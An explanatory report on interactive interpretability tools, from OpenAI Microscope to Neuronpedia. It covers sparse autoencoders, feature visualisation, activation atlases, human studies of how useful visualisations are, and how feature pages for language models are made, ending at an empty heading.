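# Interactive tools published with interpretability papers: how they work, what readers can check with them, and what they cost to keep online

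## What these tools are and the three levels of access they give

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Since 2020, some researchers have put interactive artifacts online, either with a paper or in place of one. These are web tools that let readers explore the evidence by looking up one part of a network, testing it on their own text, or following a computation that the authors traced.

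*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that responds to cars in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. The neuron fires when wheels appear at the bottom of the image patch it covers and windows at the top. The same six people, then at OpenAI, also built Microscope, a site with a page for every neuron in a few image models. OpenAI introduced the site with an example of what one researcher might tell another: neuron 4c:447 (number 447 in layer 4c) is a car detector, and the network builds it from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. Each address links to that neuron's page, so a reader who doubts the claim can look at images that excite each of the three neurons, or any other neuron on the site.

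### Neurons, features and superposition

A neuron is a single unit of a network that outputs one number, its activation, for each input. In InceptionV1, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer and applies a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers a layer produces on an input. This list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

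Unlike the car neuron, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues call these neurons polysemantic. Their example is 4e:55, also in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To test whether it was detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share, they used feature visualisation, which generates an image to excite a neuron as strongly as possible. The results showed recognisable whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which suggests that the neuron responds to each separately. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are a serious obstacle to understanding a network neuron by neuron, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another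 with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Olah and colleagues found an example in a network that had a neuron for cars alone. In the next layer, the network spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture. A network has room for these extra concepts because, although a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a September 2022 follow-up by researchers at Anthropic, uses small models in which the origins of polysemantic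 neurons can be fully understood, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's series of interpretability papers.

Superposition cannot be the only reason neurons are ambiguous. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common situations, A to D, each call for a different next word, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average error of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the error is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron even though nothing is in superposition. This result helped persuade Bricken and colleagues to give up trying to train language models without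 ambiguous neurons.

They looked instead for better units in existing models. In this report, a feature (some sources say "latent") is a direction in a model's activations that is meant to stand for one concept. A single neuron is the special case of a direction that runs along one axis. The words "meant to" are there because Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether a model is in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

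### The sparse autoencoder

The standard way to find such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary. For an activation vector *x* it computes:

```
f    = ReLU(W_e x + b)
x̂    = W_d f + c
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i
```

The first line, the encoder, turns *x* into a longer list *f* with one number per feature, and the ReLU sets many of these numbers to exactly zero. The second line rebuilds the activation as x̂. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and the feature's value in *f* sets how much of that direction is added to the sum. The vectors *b* and *c* are constant offsets. Bricken and colleagues subtract an offset from *x* before encoding it, which multiplies out to the same form.

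Training reduces a loss whose two terms pull against each other. The reconstruction error falls as x̂ gets closer to *x*. The sparsity penalty is the total feature activation multiplied by λ, a strength the researcher sets. In a made-up example with two neurons and three features, the activation is (3, 4) and the feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length one. Three parts of the first direction plus four of the second reconstruct the activation perfectly, with a penalty of 7λ. Five parts of the third also reconstruct it perfectly, with a penalty of only 5λ, so the loss favors using the single feature.

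Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer language model, studying a part with 512 neurons. They collected 8 billion activation vectors and trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, doing most of their detailed work on one with 4,096. Recovering 4,096 numbers from 512 is possible only if nearly all of the 4,096 are zero on any given input, which is the reason for the penalty.

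For most machine-learning systems, falling error on held-out data is good evidence of success. Bricken and colleagues looked for a comparable measure of a dictionary's quality but found none that satisfied them, so people had to look at the features. The lack of such a measure explains much of the demand for interactive tools.

### Three levels of access

How far a reader can check a claim about a neuron or feature depends on what its authors put online. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that a family of neurons detects curves, and these require different kinds of access. Two rely on images synthesised to excite the neuron and photographs that already do. Two more require new inputs, either drawings of curves with varying bends and angles or photographs rotated in steps until one neuron stops responding and its neighbour starts. The remaining three examine the network's weights to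 see how earlier neurons build the detector, which later neurons use it, and whether weights set by hand can do the same job.

Some tools only show results computed in advance, which is enough for displaying visualisations. Microscope works this way, as does the feature browser that Bricken and colleagues published, which has example texts for every feature in 90 dictionaries. Readers can inspect the evidence behind a paper, including the large part left out of it, but they can't see results that weren't computed in advance. Stable page addresses also make clear which object a claim is about. OpenAI mentions that researchers have been confused about which of five versions of InceptionV1 somebody had in mind. Stored pages also save computing time, since OpenAI says that visualising a network systematically can take up to hundreds of hours on a graphics processor (GPU).

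A live artifact runs the model on the reader's own input. The main host of such tools is Neuronpedia, a platform created by the engineer Johnny Lin. Visitors can enter a text and search more than 50 million stored features and vectors for those that respond most strongly to it. They can also test one feature on their own sentence, or steer the model by adding or removing a feature's direction while the model runs. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a graph tool that takes a visitor's prompt and within seconds returns an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others and to the output. These tools allow checks that stored pages don't. For example, a reader who suspects that a "cities" feature also responds to rivers can test it on a sentence about the Danube. The host still decides which models and methods are available and how much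 visitors can use them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) set a default limit of 120 requests an hour per user for a tool that translates activations into English.

A reader who has the code, weights and data can redo the analysis without relying on the host. In March 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) released the platform's code and more than four terabytes of data, covering eleven models and over 60 million features and similar objects. Anyone can now run a private copy and load their own dictionaries into it. Others use released code and data to build new tools. The *Jacobian Lens Playground* combines Anthropic's code for the Jacobian lens, a 2026 method that reads a model's intermediate activations as words the model is disposed to say, with lenses that Neuronpedia had fitted to particular models. It also includes a script for fitting new lenses.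 According to its documentation, about 100 prompts are enough for a useful first lens, while the released lenses were fitted on 1,000.

Redoing an analysis means changing the authors' choices, such as the size of the dictionary or the texts it learned from, and checking whether the finding still holds. The software is also worth changing, because it can produce wrong outputs. Lin tested interp-engine, the program that now runs Neuronpedia's live tools, by comparing its results on more than 50 models with those of other programs. He reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* (2026) that he found several wrong outputs from the other programs.

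The same finding can be available at more than one level of access. Microscope's static pages save readers the work of making the pictures, but the image models and the software used were also public, so a determined reader could always have produced the pictures from scratch.

### Open-weight and closed models

Both live tools and independent reanalysis need the model's parameters. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and run it. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private. Anthropic's Claude is closed, so outsiders can only send it text and get text back. They never receive the activations in between, which SAEs, attribution graphs and the Jacobian lens all work on. A developer studying its own model can, as Anthropic puts it, "simultaneously record the activation of every neuron in the network",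 silence or stimulate neurons, and test the response to any input.

In practice, then, outsiders have only stored pages for checking a claim about Claude. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, provides stored results for Claude and refers readers to Neuronpedia for readouts on open models. One interactive figure covers a prompt that asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. Readers can move over any word and layer to see the top-ranked readouts, including "halfway" and "done", which occur in neither the prompt nor the reply, but they cannot edit the prompt, for example to make the model count to six. Lin and Chanin (2026) report in *Welcome to the J-Space* that the lens was running on 12 open-weight models on Neuronpedia within a week of launch.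 Neuronpedia's graph tool had the same split in June 2025. It offered Anthropic's finished graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku alongside graphs for Gemma-2-2B, but visitors could generate new ones only for Gemma.

A developer could in principle host a live tool for a closed model without releasing the parameters. Outsiders could then try new inputs, but they would still depend on the developer's server for every check and could not redo the analysis with different choices.

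A test on Gemma is evidence about the method and about Gemma. It applies to Claude only to the extent that different networks learn the same features. Olah and colleagues proposed this idea, which they called universality, but said in 2020 that they had only anecdotal evidence for it. Bricken and colleagues later found signs of it in small language models. A reader who confirms that the Jacobian lens gives sensible words on an open model has good reason to think it can work on Claude, but can't check the particular readouts that Anthropic chose to publish.

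### From Microscope to the releases of 2026

- 2020: OpenAI opens Microscope, with stored images for neurons in image models.
- May 2023: OpenAI uses GPT-4 to describe the neurons of its much older GPT-2, and publishes the work as what the software developer Simon Willison, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, called a "fascinating interactive paper".
- Summer 2023: Lin starts Neuronpedia as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. For a while it is a game with pixel art and leaderboards, whose players write more than 10,000 explanations of neurons. In early 2024 he drops the game and turns the site into a platform for researchers.
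- October 2023: Bricken and colleagues publish their browser of SAE features.
- May 2024: Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed commercial model.
- March 2025: Neuronpedia's code and data become public.
- May 2025: Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announces a library that makes attribution graphs for open-weight models, with Neuronpedia as host of the interface. Users generate almost 5,000 graphs in the first two weeks or so.

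Releases came nearly every month in 2026, most of them on Neuronpedia. In January, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced pages, some still incomplete, for ten Gemma 3 models. They cover more than 64 million features from SAEs and from transcoders, which are sparse networks that learn to imitate one of a model's layers. In April, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) added graphs that also cover attention, which moves information between words. The tool that turns activations into English followed in May, and the Jacobian lens in July.

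The latest post listed in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* is dated 9 November 2026, when the platform added 8.6 million neurons from nine models. The same release added *ICA Lens*, a toolkit for finding meaningful directions with independent component analysis, an older statistical technique that avoids the compute-intensive step of training a dictionary.

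## OpenAI Microscope and pages for neurons in image models

OpenAI's *Microscope*, the oldest tool on that list, opened in April 2020 with pictures for "every significant layer and neuron" in a small set of image models. OpenAI's announcement lists the number of models as eight in its opening lines and nine further down. Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* and InfoQ both reported eight. The set included AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, InceptionV1, which won it in 2014, and ResNet v2. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* reported that the collection contained millions of images. OpenAI compared these networks to the "model organisms" of biology, the few species that many laboratories study in depth.

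A visitor to the site chose a location in a network and a technique to apply there. Microscope drew each network as a graph whose nodes were layers, each containing hundreds of units. Some techniques work only on units or only on layers. Feature visualisation, for example, needs a single unit, while DeepDream, a 2015 method, looks for images that activate a whole layer.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small detector at every position in an image. "Neuron 4c:447" is therefore a channel rather than a single neuron. A channel is a grid of activations, one for each position, all computed with the same weights. The studies below use "unit", "channel" and "feature map" for the same thing.

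OpenAI justified the site by its speed, as well as by the GPU time it saves and the fixed address it gives each neuron. Producing pictures of a neuron by hand is tedious, and stored pages cut the wait from minutes to seconds. The team called this speed essential to discovering high-low frequency detectors, which few people would have thought to look for. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of their image patch and smooth areas on the other, and they seem to help the network find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

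OpenAI also hoped that people would compare models, according to InfoQ. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and Microscope has pages for several networks, so a reader can look for more such matches. Similar pictures are weak evidence of similar neurons, because, as Olah and colleagues point out, a detector for fur texture and one for dog bodies could respond to almost the same photographs.

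### How the synthetic image is made

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the method behind the site's best-known pictures. Their code grew into Lucid, the library that OpenAI used to generate the visualisations in Microscope. Training a network holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Feature visualisation holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image, looking for

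```
x* = argmax [ a(x) − R(x) ]
```

Here *x* is an image, *a(x)* is the activation of the chosen unit (for a channel, the average over all positions), and *R(x)* is a regulariser, a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural. The search goes like this:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the network on it and record the unit's activation.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that would raise the activation.
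4. Move all the pixels a little in that direction, allowing for the penalty.
5. Repeat. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps for most of their pictures.

Without the regulariser, the search produces images full of noise and fine repeating patterns that excite the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a network misclassifies them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert don't fully understand why the patterns form, but they suspect the steps in which the network shrinks its grid of activations, because these steps leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

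One way to reduce noise is to penalise rapid change between neighbouring pixels. For example, if the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between neighbours, the flickering row 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3, while the clean edge 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of 1. The penalty therefore discourages noise, but it also suppresses real edges. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect and the same drawback.

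Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step. A noise pattern that excites the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place then no longer scores well. This changes the first term of the formula rather than adding a penalty *R(x)*, because the image must now excite the unit across many slightly altered copies.

The strongest remedy is to train a second network on real images and search only among the images it can produce. This gives the most photorealistic results, but it may be unclear which of the two networks a given part of the picture comes from.

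The choice of regulariser determines how a picture might mislead the reader. A weak one produces a picture that contains little except what excites the unit but may look like nothing the network meets in use, while a strong one produces a realistic picture that may include things that merely tend to accompany the cause. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert chose fairly weak regularisation. At each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to five degrees and shifted it again. They also ran the search on the image's frequencies and decorrelated colours instead of its raw pixels. This made the pictures look much better, although they couldn't tell whether it only sped up the search or also acted as a regulariser. OpenAI's announcement names the library used to make Microscope's pictures but doesn't give the settings.

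Even a good picture may show only one of several things that excite a unit. For unit 143 in layer 4a of InceptionV1, the ordinary search gave an image with eyes and downward curves, which suggests a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some of these had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit was more likely responding to fur. Photographs that excite the unit broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with about the colour and texture of dog fur. The extra term can also put unrelated details, such as stray eyes, into the images, because it pushes them to differ.

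### Photographs and test patterns

Microscope also had dataset examples, the pieces of training images that activate a unit most. These show what the unit responds to in practice and can reveal several unrelated causes at once, but they are worse than synthetic images at separating a cause from the things that usually appear with it. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear on dogs' faces, so a page of dog photographs can't show whether the unit responds to the eyes or the face. A synthetic image can, at least in principle, because the search that produces it adds only what raises the activation.

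The site's synthetic tuning curves use a method from neuroscience, in which the researcher draws a family of test patterns that vary in a controlled way and plots how strongly the unit responds to each. Using such patterns, Olah and colleagues found that curve detectors fire only near their own orientation and respond weakly to straight lines and sharp corners. This is a stricter test than looking at the images that activate a unit most strongly, because it includes patterns the unit should not respond to.

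On Microscope, however, OpenAI had chosen the patterns in advance. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) had earlier introduced open-source software that let users hold an object up to a webcam and watch the activations in every layer change live. Users had to install that software and run a network themselves, while Microscope's stored pages needed only a browser.

### How much of the car claim the pages can support

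In its car example, OpenAI claims that three units detect wheels, windows and cars, and that the network builds the car detector from the wheel and window detectors.

The pages offer evidence for the claims about what each unit detects. If the synthetic image for 4b:373 shows wheels and the photographs that excite it most are of wheels, a reader has good reason to accept that it detects wheels. Olah and colleagues consider this combination quite a strong argument on its own, because the synthetic image shows what causes the response and the photographs can reveal a second, unrelated cause. If the photographs were mostly of dinner plates, the reader could reject that claim. It would be harder to notice that a wheel detector also fires weakly for plates, because the page shows the photographs that excite the unit most.

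Readers can't tell from three pages showing wheels, windows and cars whether the network builds the car detector from the other two units. The car detector could equally rely on other units that respond to headlights or road surfaces, while the wheel unit feeds something else.

To tell these apart, a reader needs the weights that connect the units. A small grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects any two channels in neighbouring layers. A positive weight means that the earlier unit excites the later one when it fires at that position, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. If the claim is right, the grid from the wheel unit to the car unit should be positive near the bottom, and the grid from the window unit should be positive near the top. Olah and colleagues describe this pattern, and their article linked to separate weight-explorer pages for 4c:447 and the window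 unit. They simplified the grids slightly. Where a connection in InceptionV1 passes through an intermediate layer, they multiplied the two sets of weights and left out the ReLU between them.

Weights show that a connection exists and what sign it has, but not how much the car unit, 4c:447, depends on it when the network looks at real photographs, since hundreds of other units also feed into 4c:447. The direct test is to run the network on photographs of cars after zeroing the weights from 4b:373 to 4c:447, and see whether 4c:447 responds less. Olah and colleagues consider claims about circuits falsifiable because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights do. Their published evidence for the car detector consists of the weights themselves. Microscope couldn't run this test, but a reader with some programming skill could, since InceptionV1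 is an open-weight model.

Superposition is also a problem for a site with one page per unit. A reader looking for cars in the layer after 4c could easily miss the car signal because dog detectors carry it.

### Activation atlases

Activation atlases, which researchers at Google and OpenAI had published a year earlier, avoid this problem by mapping many whole activations instead of single units. To make one for a layer, according to Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, the researchers:

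1. ran a million images through the network and kept the activation vector at one random position in each;
2. used UMAP, an algorithm that squeezes long vectors into two dimensions, to lay the vectors out on a plane with similar ones close together;
3. drew a grid over the plane and averaged the vectors in each cell;
4. made a synthetic image for each average, with a variant of feature visualisation.

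An activation atlas is a large sheet of small pictures in which neighbouring cells show related things, such as animal ears, plants or buildings. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) labels each cell with the class it most supports, based on a linear approximation of the cell's effect on the network's output. The size of a cell reflects how many activations fell into it. An atlas depends on the images used to make it, and the average activation in a cell may not match any activation the network produced.

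Atlases can suggest tests that nobody had planned. In an atlas comparing woks with frying pans, OpenAI noticed that noodles counted as evidence for a wok. Pasting noodles into the corner of a picture then fooled the model 45% of the time. Other attacks that people designed from the atlases succeeded in up to 93% of cases. The car claim needs the same kind of test, in which someone forms a hypothesis from the pictures, changes the input and counts how often the model behaves as predicted.

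### Whether the pictures help people predict a unit

Both Microscope and the atlases rely on people being able to learn what a unit does by looking at a synthetic image. A group at the University of Tübingen tested this by asking people to predict a unit's response.

The first experiment in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) had ten participants. On each trial, a participant saw example images that excite a unit of InceptionV1 most and least, then picked which of two new photographs would also excite it strongly. Guessing would give 50%. Participants were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic images and 92% when they were ordinary photographs, which the researchers had meant only as a baseline. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7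 seconds faster.

In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap widened to 91% for photographs against 72%. Experts did no better than lay people. Units that researchers had picked because they looked interpretable were only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. When people had a single image as a guide, photographs still did better, at 73% against about 65%.

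One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage as guides because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how a network handles natural images, so natural images are the right test. That seems fair for predicting ordinary behaviour, but it doesn't show that photographs are better at isolating causes, which is the advantage *Feature Visualization* claimed for synthetic images. The task was also easy by design, because one of the two test photographs excited the unit very strongly and the other hardly at all.

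In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested how well people understand what causes a unit to activate. The participants were 323 crowd workers, plus the two first authors as experts. They saw two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a unit, each with a square covering a different part. One square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to say which copy still excited the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes should be able to tell that covering the tail reduces the activation less.

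People were right 68% of the time with synthetic images as a guide (the paper's results section gives 67%). They still reached 60% with no guide, because a covered background usually matters less than a covered object. Other guides gave 66% to 67%: natural photographs, photographs blurred except for the important patch, and a mixture of photographs and synthetic images. The mixture is closest to a Microscope page, but it didn't measurably help people more than either kind alone. Simple rules that use no guide, such as always choosing the copy where the main object is easier to see, reached 63%. The experts scored only one to six percentage points higher than the crowd, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

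People predicted the effect of the square well for a few units, but for most they were at or just above chance. A reader of a neuron page therefore can't assume that a clear-looking picture is a good guide to the unit's behavior.

### What an image of the maximum leaves open

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone with control over a model can alter it so that its visualisations show something unrelated, such as the Mona Lisa, while the model classifies photographs almost exactly as before. This matters for an auditor who receives a model from a company with something to hide, but less for Microscope, whose models were public and whose makers had no reason to tamper with them.

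Geirhos and colleagues' check on an unaltered InceptionV1 is more relevant. They fed the network synthetic images made for its output classes, such as "cat", and compared the activations in each layer with those from real photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs from the same class, and 0 means no more similar than photographs from different classes. The synthetic images scored around 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third. They conclude that these images don't explain how the network processes natural ones. Some mismatch is expected in the earliest layers because synthetic images have unnatural colours and textures, but it extended into layers that are supposed to recognise parts of objects. They tested only images made for the final layer, so the result applies to a mid-network unit such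 as 4c:447 only by extension.

A reader can also learn little from the synthetic image about how a unit responds to most inputs, because the image only approximates the input at which the unit's activation is highest. Suppose two units each take a single number *x* between 0 and 1 that measures how car-like a picture is. One computes *x* and responds even to pictures vaguely like a car, while the other computes *x*¹⁰⁰ and responds only to near-perfect ones. Both peak at 1, so their visualisations are identical, but for a picture that scores 0.9, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives about 0.00003.

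Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version. Someone who knows only the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, and the values there, can guess the halfway value for any other input and be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of reading the visualisations is guaranteed to do better. Better guarantees are possible only for very simple functions, such as constants or straight lines in one input. This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured. People may do better because real units are more regular than the worst case. Photographs from the whole range of a unit's activations, not just the top, would help readers tell apart the two made-up units above.

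These experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used image classifiers, mostly InceptionV1. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore rather than confirm, and always with other evidence, such as photographs. Newer tools can build in that advice. For example, an independent browser for InceptionV1, with pages such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, shows each synthetic image with the ten photographs that activate the unit most and crops of the regions responsible. It labels the synthetic image "a visual hypothesis".

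## How a feature page for a language model is made

Microscope's synthetic images have no widely used counterpart for text, because the search that produces them changes every pixel slightly at each step, and a word cannot be changed slightly. Pages for language models therefore use existing text. Their makers run a large collection of it through the model and keep the passages on which a neuron or feature fires. A typical recent example is Neuronpedia's page for feature 141630 in a dictionary for Gemma 3 27B, the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models. The feature is labeled "the concept of drift".

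### From dictionary to page

The dictionary is an SAE from Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders that Google DeepMind (2025) announced that December. Each layer of Gemma reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. The SAE uses 262,144 features to represent the residual stream after layer 16, about a quarter of the way through the model.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) changes the standard training recipe. Each feature has its own threshold and stays at exactly zero until its value exceeds that threshold. The penalty counts the features above zero instead of adding up their activations. In the earlier example, the penalty for representing the activation (3, 4) is now 2λ with the first two directions and λ with the third alone, however large the feature activations are. This matters for the pages because a feature is either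 zero on a token (a word or a piece of a word) or above its threshold, so there is no long tail of faint activations just above zero.

To make pages from a dictionary, Decode Research, an organisation that works on Neuronpedia, uses its own open-source program, *SAEDashboard* (2024). It grew out of a library by Callum McDougall that reproduces the pages Anthropic had published. McDougall's library, according to the *sae-vis announcement post*, can also start from a prompt and list the features that score highest on it. Making a page for a feature takes six steps:

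1. Cut the text into prompts of equal length. The drift page used 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens from two public collections of chat conversations, about 122 million tokens in all.
2. Run the model on every prompt and record the residual stream after layer 16 at each token.
3. Run the SAE's encoder on each of these vectors to get the activation of every feature.
4. For each feature, keep the passages with the highest activations. Pages in Anthropic's style also divide the range between zero and the highest activation into bands and keep a few passages from each.
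5. Count the tokens on which the feature fires and divide by the number of tokens. This gives its density.
6. Calculate which output tokens the feature's direction raises or lowers.

Step 3 produces about 32 trillion numbers for this dictionary, one for each pair of a feature and a token. Nearly all are zero, since only about 50 features fire on a typical token at this sparsity setting, but that still leaves about six billion nonzero activations. The program works through the features in batches, keeps a small set of passages for each and discards the rest. A reader of the finished page can't recover the discarded data without running the model again.

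Step 6 needs no text. To predict the next token, the model compares its final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and gives each token a score, or logit. A higher logit means a more likely token. A feature with direction *d* adds a multiple of *d* to the running vector, so its direct effect on the logit of a token with stored vector *u* is proportional to

```
effect = u · d
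```

In a made-up two-dimensional example, *d* is (0.6, 0.8). A token with the vector (1, 1) gets an effect of 1.4, and one with (−1, −0.5) gets −1. The page lists the tokens with the highest and lowest effects. The calculation leaves out what the layers in between do with the feature. For a feature at layer 16, those layers make up about three quarters of the network. Later layers might use a feature to determine what a sentence is about even if its direction doesn't point at any particular next word.

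### The panels of a page

Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide in the site's documentation, describes the standard layout. The drift page has the following parts:

- The address contains the model, the dictionary and the feature's number. Programs can fetch the page's data in a machine-readable form.
- The label comes with the name of the model that wrote it, here Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. One of the site's labelling methods gives the model the 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the top ten logits, according to Neuronpedia, so a label can inherit the faults of the examples. Visitors can vote on labels and add their own.
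- The list of similar features ranks others by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. It is useful in a wide dictionary because a concept that takes one feature in a small SAE may split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE.
- The configuration gives the SAE's file name, the number and length of the prompts and the text they came from. Older pages also list such things as the type of SAE and the length of text it was trained on. For Gemma 3, readers have to look these up in the paper.
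- The positive and negative logits are the ten tokens the feature raises most and the ten it lowers most. The Gemma 3 pages print the negative values without a minus sign, so only the heading gives their direction.
- The density on the drift page is 0.004%, or one token in 25,000. With about 50 of 262,144 features firing at a time, the average feature fires on one token in 5,200, so this one is rarer than most.
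- The top activations are passages with the feature's activation marked on each token.

Some pages also list correlated neurons, whose activations tend to rise and fall with the feature's. If the host runs the model, the page has a box for testing the feature on new text. Visitors can leave comments, add the feature to public lists and embed the page in another website. Nobody had commented on the drift feature or added it to a list, so readers couldn't tell whether anyone had checked its label.

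Bricken and colleagues consider a dictionary useful if people can describe when each feature is active, and if that description holds across varied text, including text invented to test it. The feature's effect on later layers should also fit the description, and the dictionary as a whole should account for much of what the layer does. The passages on a feature page help readers judge when the feature is active, and the logits help them judge its effects. A page for a single feature doesn't show how much of the layer the whole dictionary explains.

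When the two kinds of evidence agree, the label becomes much more credible. On Neuronpedia's page for one feature from the first Gemma Scope, the 2024 release for Gemma 2, the ten tokens listed with positive logits are all forms of "dashboard" or "dash". The strongest positive logit is 2.17, against 0.36 for the strongest negative one. The drift feature's top ten tokens include "drifted", "drifts" and "driftwood", but also "carbur", "BusABC" and a Japanese particle with almost the same value as "drifted". Its output evidence gives the label some support, with a good deal of noise.

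Logits can also fit a label without repeating it. A feature labelled "documentation links and related topics" on Neuronpedia raises "Introduction", "Installation" and "Concepts" and lowers the word "documentation" itself. That makes sense if the feature fires on a link to a manual, because the next words are likely to be the manual's headings. By contrast, a feature labelled "managed dashboard projects", from layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B, raises fragments such as "VIDED" and "Resol" by small, nearly equal amounts. Neuronpedia gives its density as 0.000%, which means it fired on fewer than about 610 of the 122 million tokens. Neither the logits nor the density supports the label, although a feature so far from the output could still have an effect that the logits miss.

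### Twenty examples out of twelve thousand

A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 fires about 12,200 times in 122 million tokens. A page that shows the feature's twenty strongest examples shows about 0.16% of those firings. Because the examples are chosen for their strength, they can't be treated as a random sample.

Suppose 2,000 of the firings are on text about boats adrift at sea, with activations between 30 and 60, and the other 10,200 are on text about statistical models going out of date, with activations below 30. All twenty top examples will be about boats. A careful reader will conclude that the feature detects drifting boats, although about five in six firings are on text about outdated models.

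Top examples are misleading here even when strong firings count for more. A feature with an activation of 60 moves the residual stream twelve times as far as one with an activation of 5, which is a fair argument for showing top examples. But if the boats average 45 and the outdated models 15, the outdated models still account for 63% of the total activation.

Passages from weaker bands help more. If the page divides the range from 0 to 60 into six equal bands and shows five passages from each, half of the thirty passages will be about outdated models. The reader can then see both meanings but not how common each is, because every band gets five passages however many firings it contains. Passages chosen at random from all the firings would show the proportions but often miss rare meanings. Twenty random passages have a 36% chance of missing a meaning that makes up 5% of the firings.

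The problem varies a lot between pages. The table below is based on the assumptions that Neuronpedia measured each density on the same text as the examples, and that each of the twenty examples contains one firing.

| Feature | Tokens in the text | Density | Approximate firings | Share in twenty examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, "dashboard" | 3.1 million | 0.003% | 94 | 21% |
| Gemma 3 27B, drift | 122 million | 0.004% | 4,900 | 0.4% |
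| GPT-2 Small, blog posts | 3.1 million | 0.694% | 21,800 | 0.09% |
| Gemma 3 1B, teaching | 101 million | 1.125% | 1.1 million | 0.002% |

Twenty examples give a fair idea of the "dashboard" feature, which fires rarely enough that a person could read every case. They give very little idea of the Gemma 3 1B feature in the last row, which makes words such as "teaching" and "Kindergarten" more likely. Running more text through the model doesn't help, because the twenty strongest examples become more extreme as the text grows. McDougall and colleagues found that features that fire often are slightly harder to interpret than rare ones, and they trained their SAEs so that no feature fires on more than 10% of tokens.

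### The same neuron on different texts

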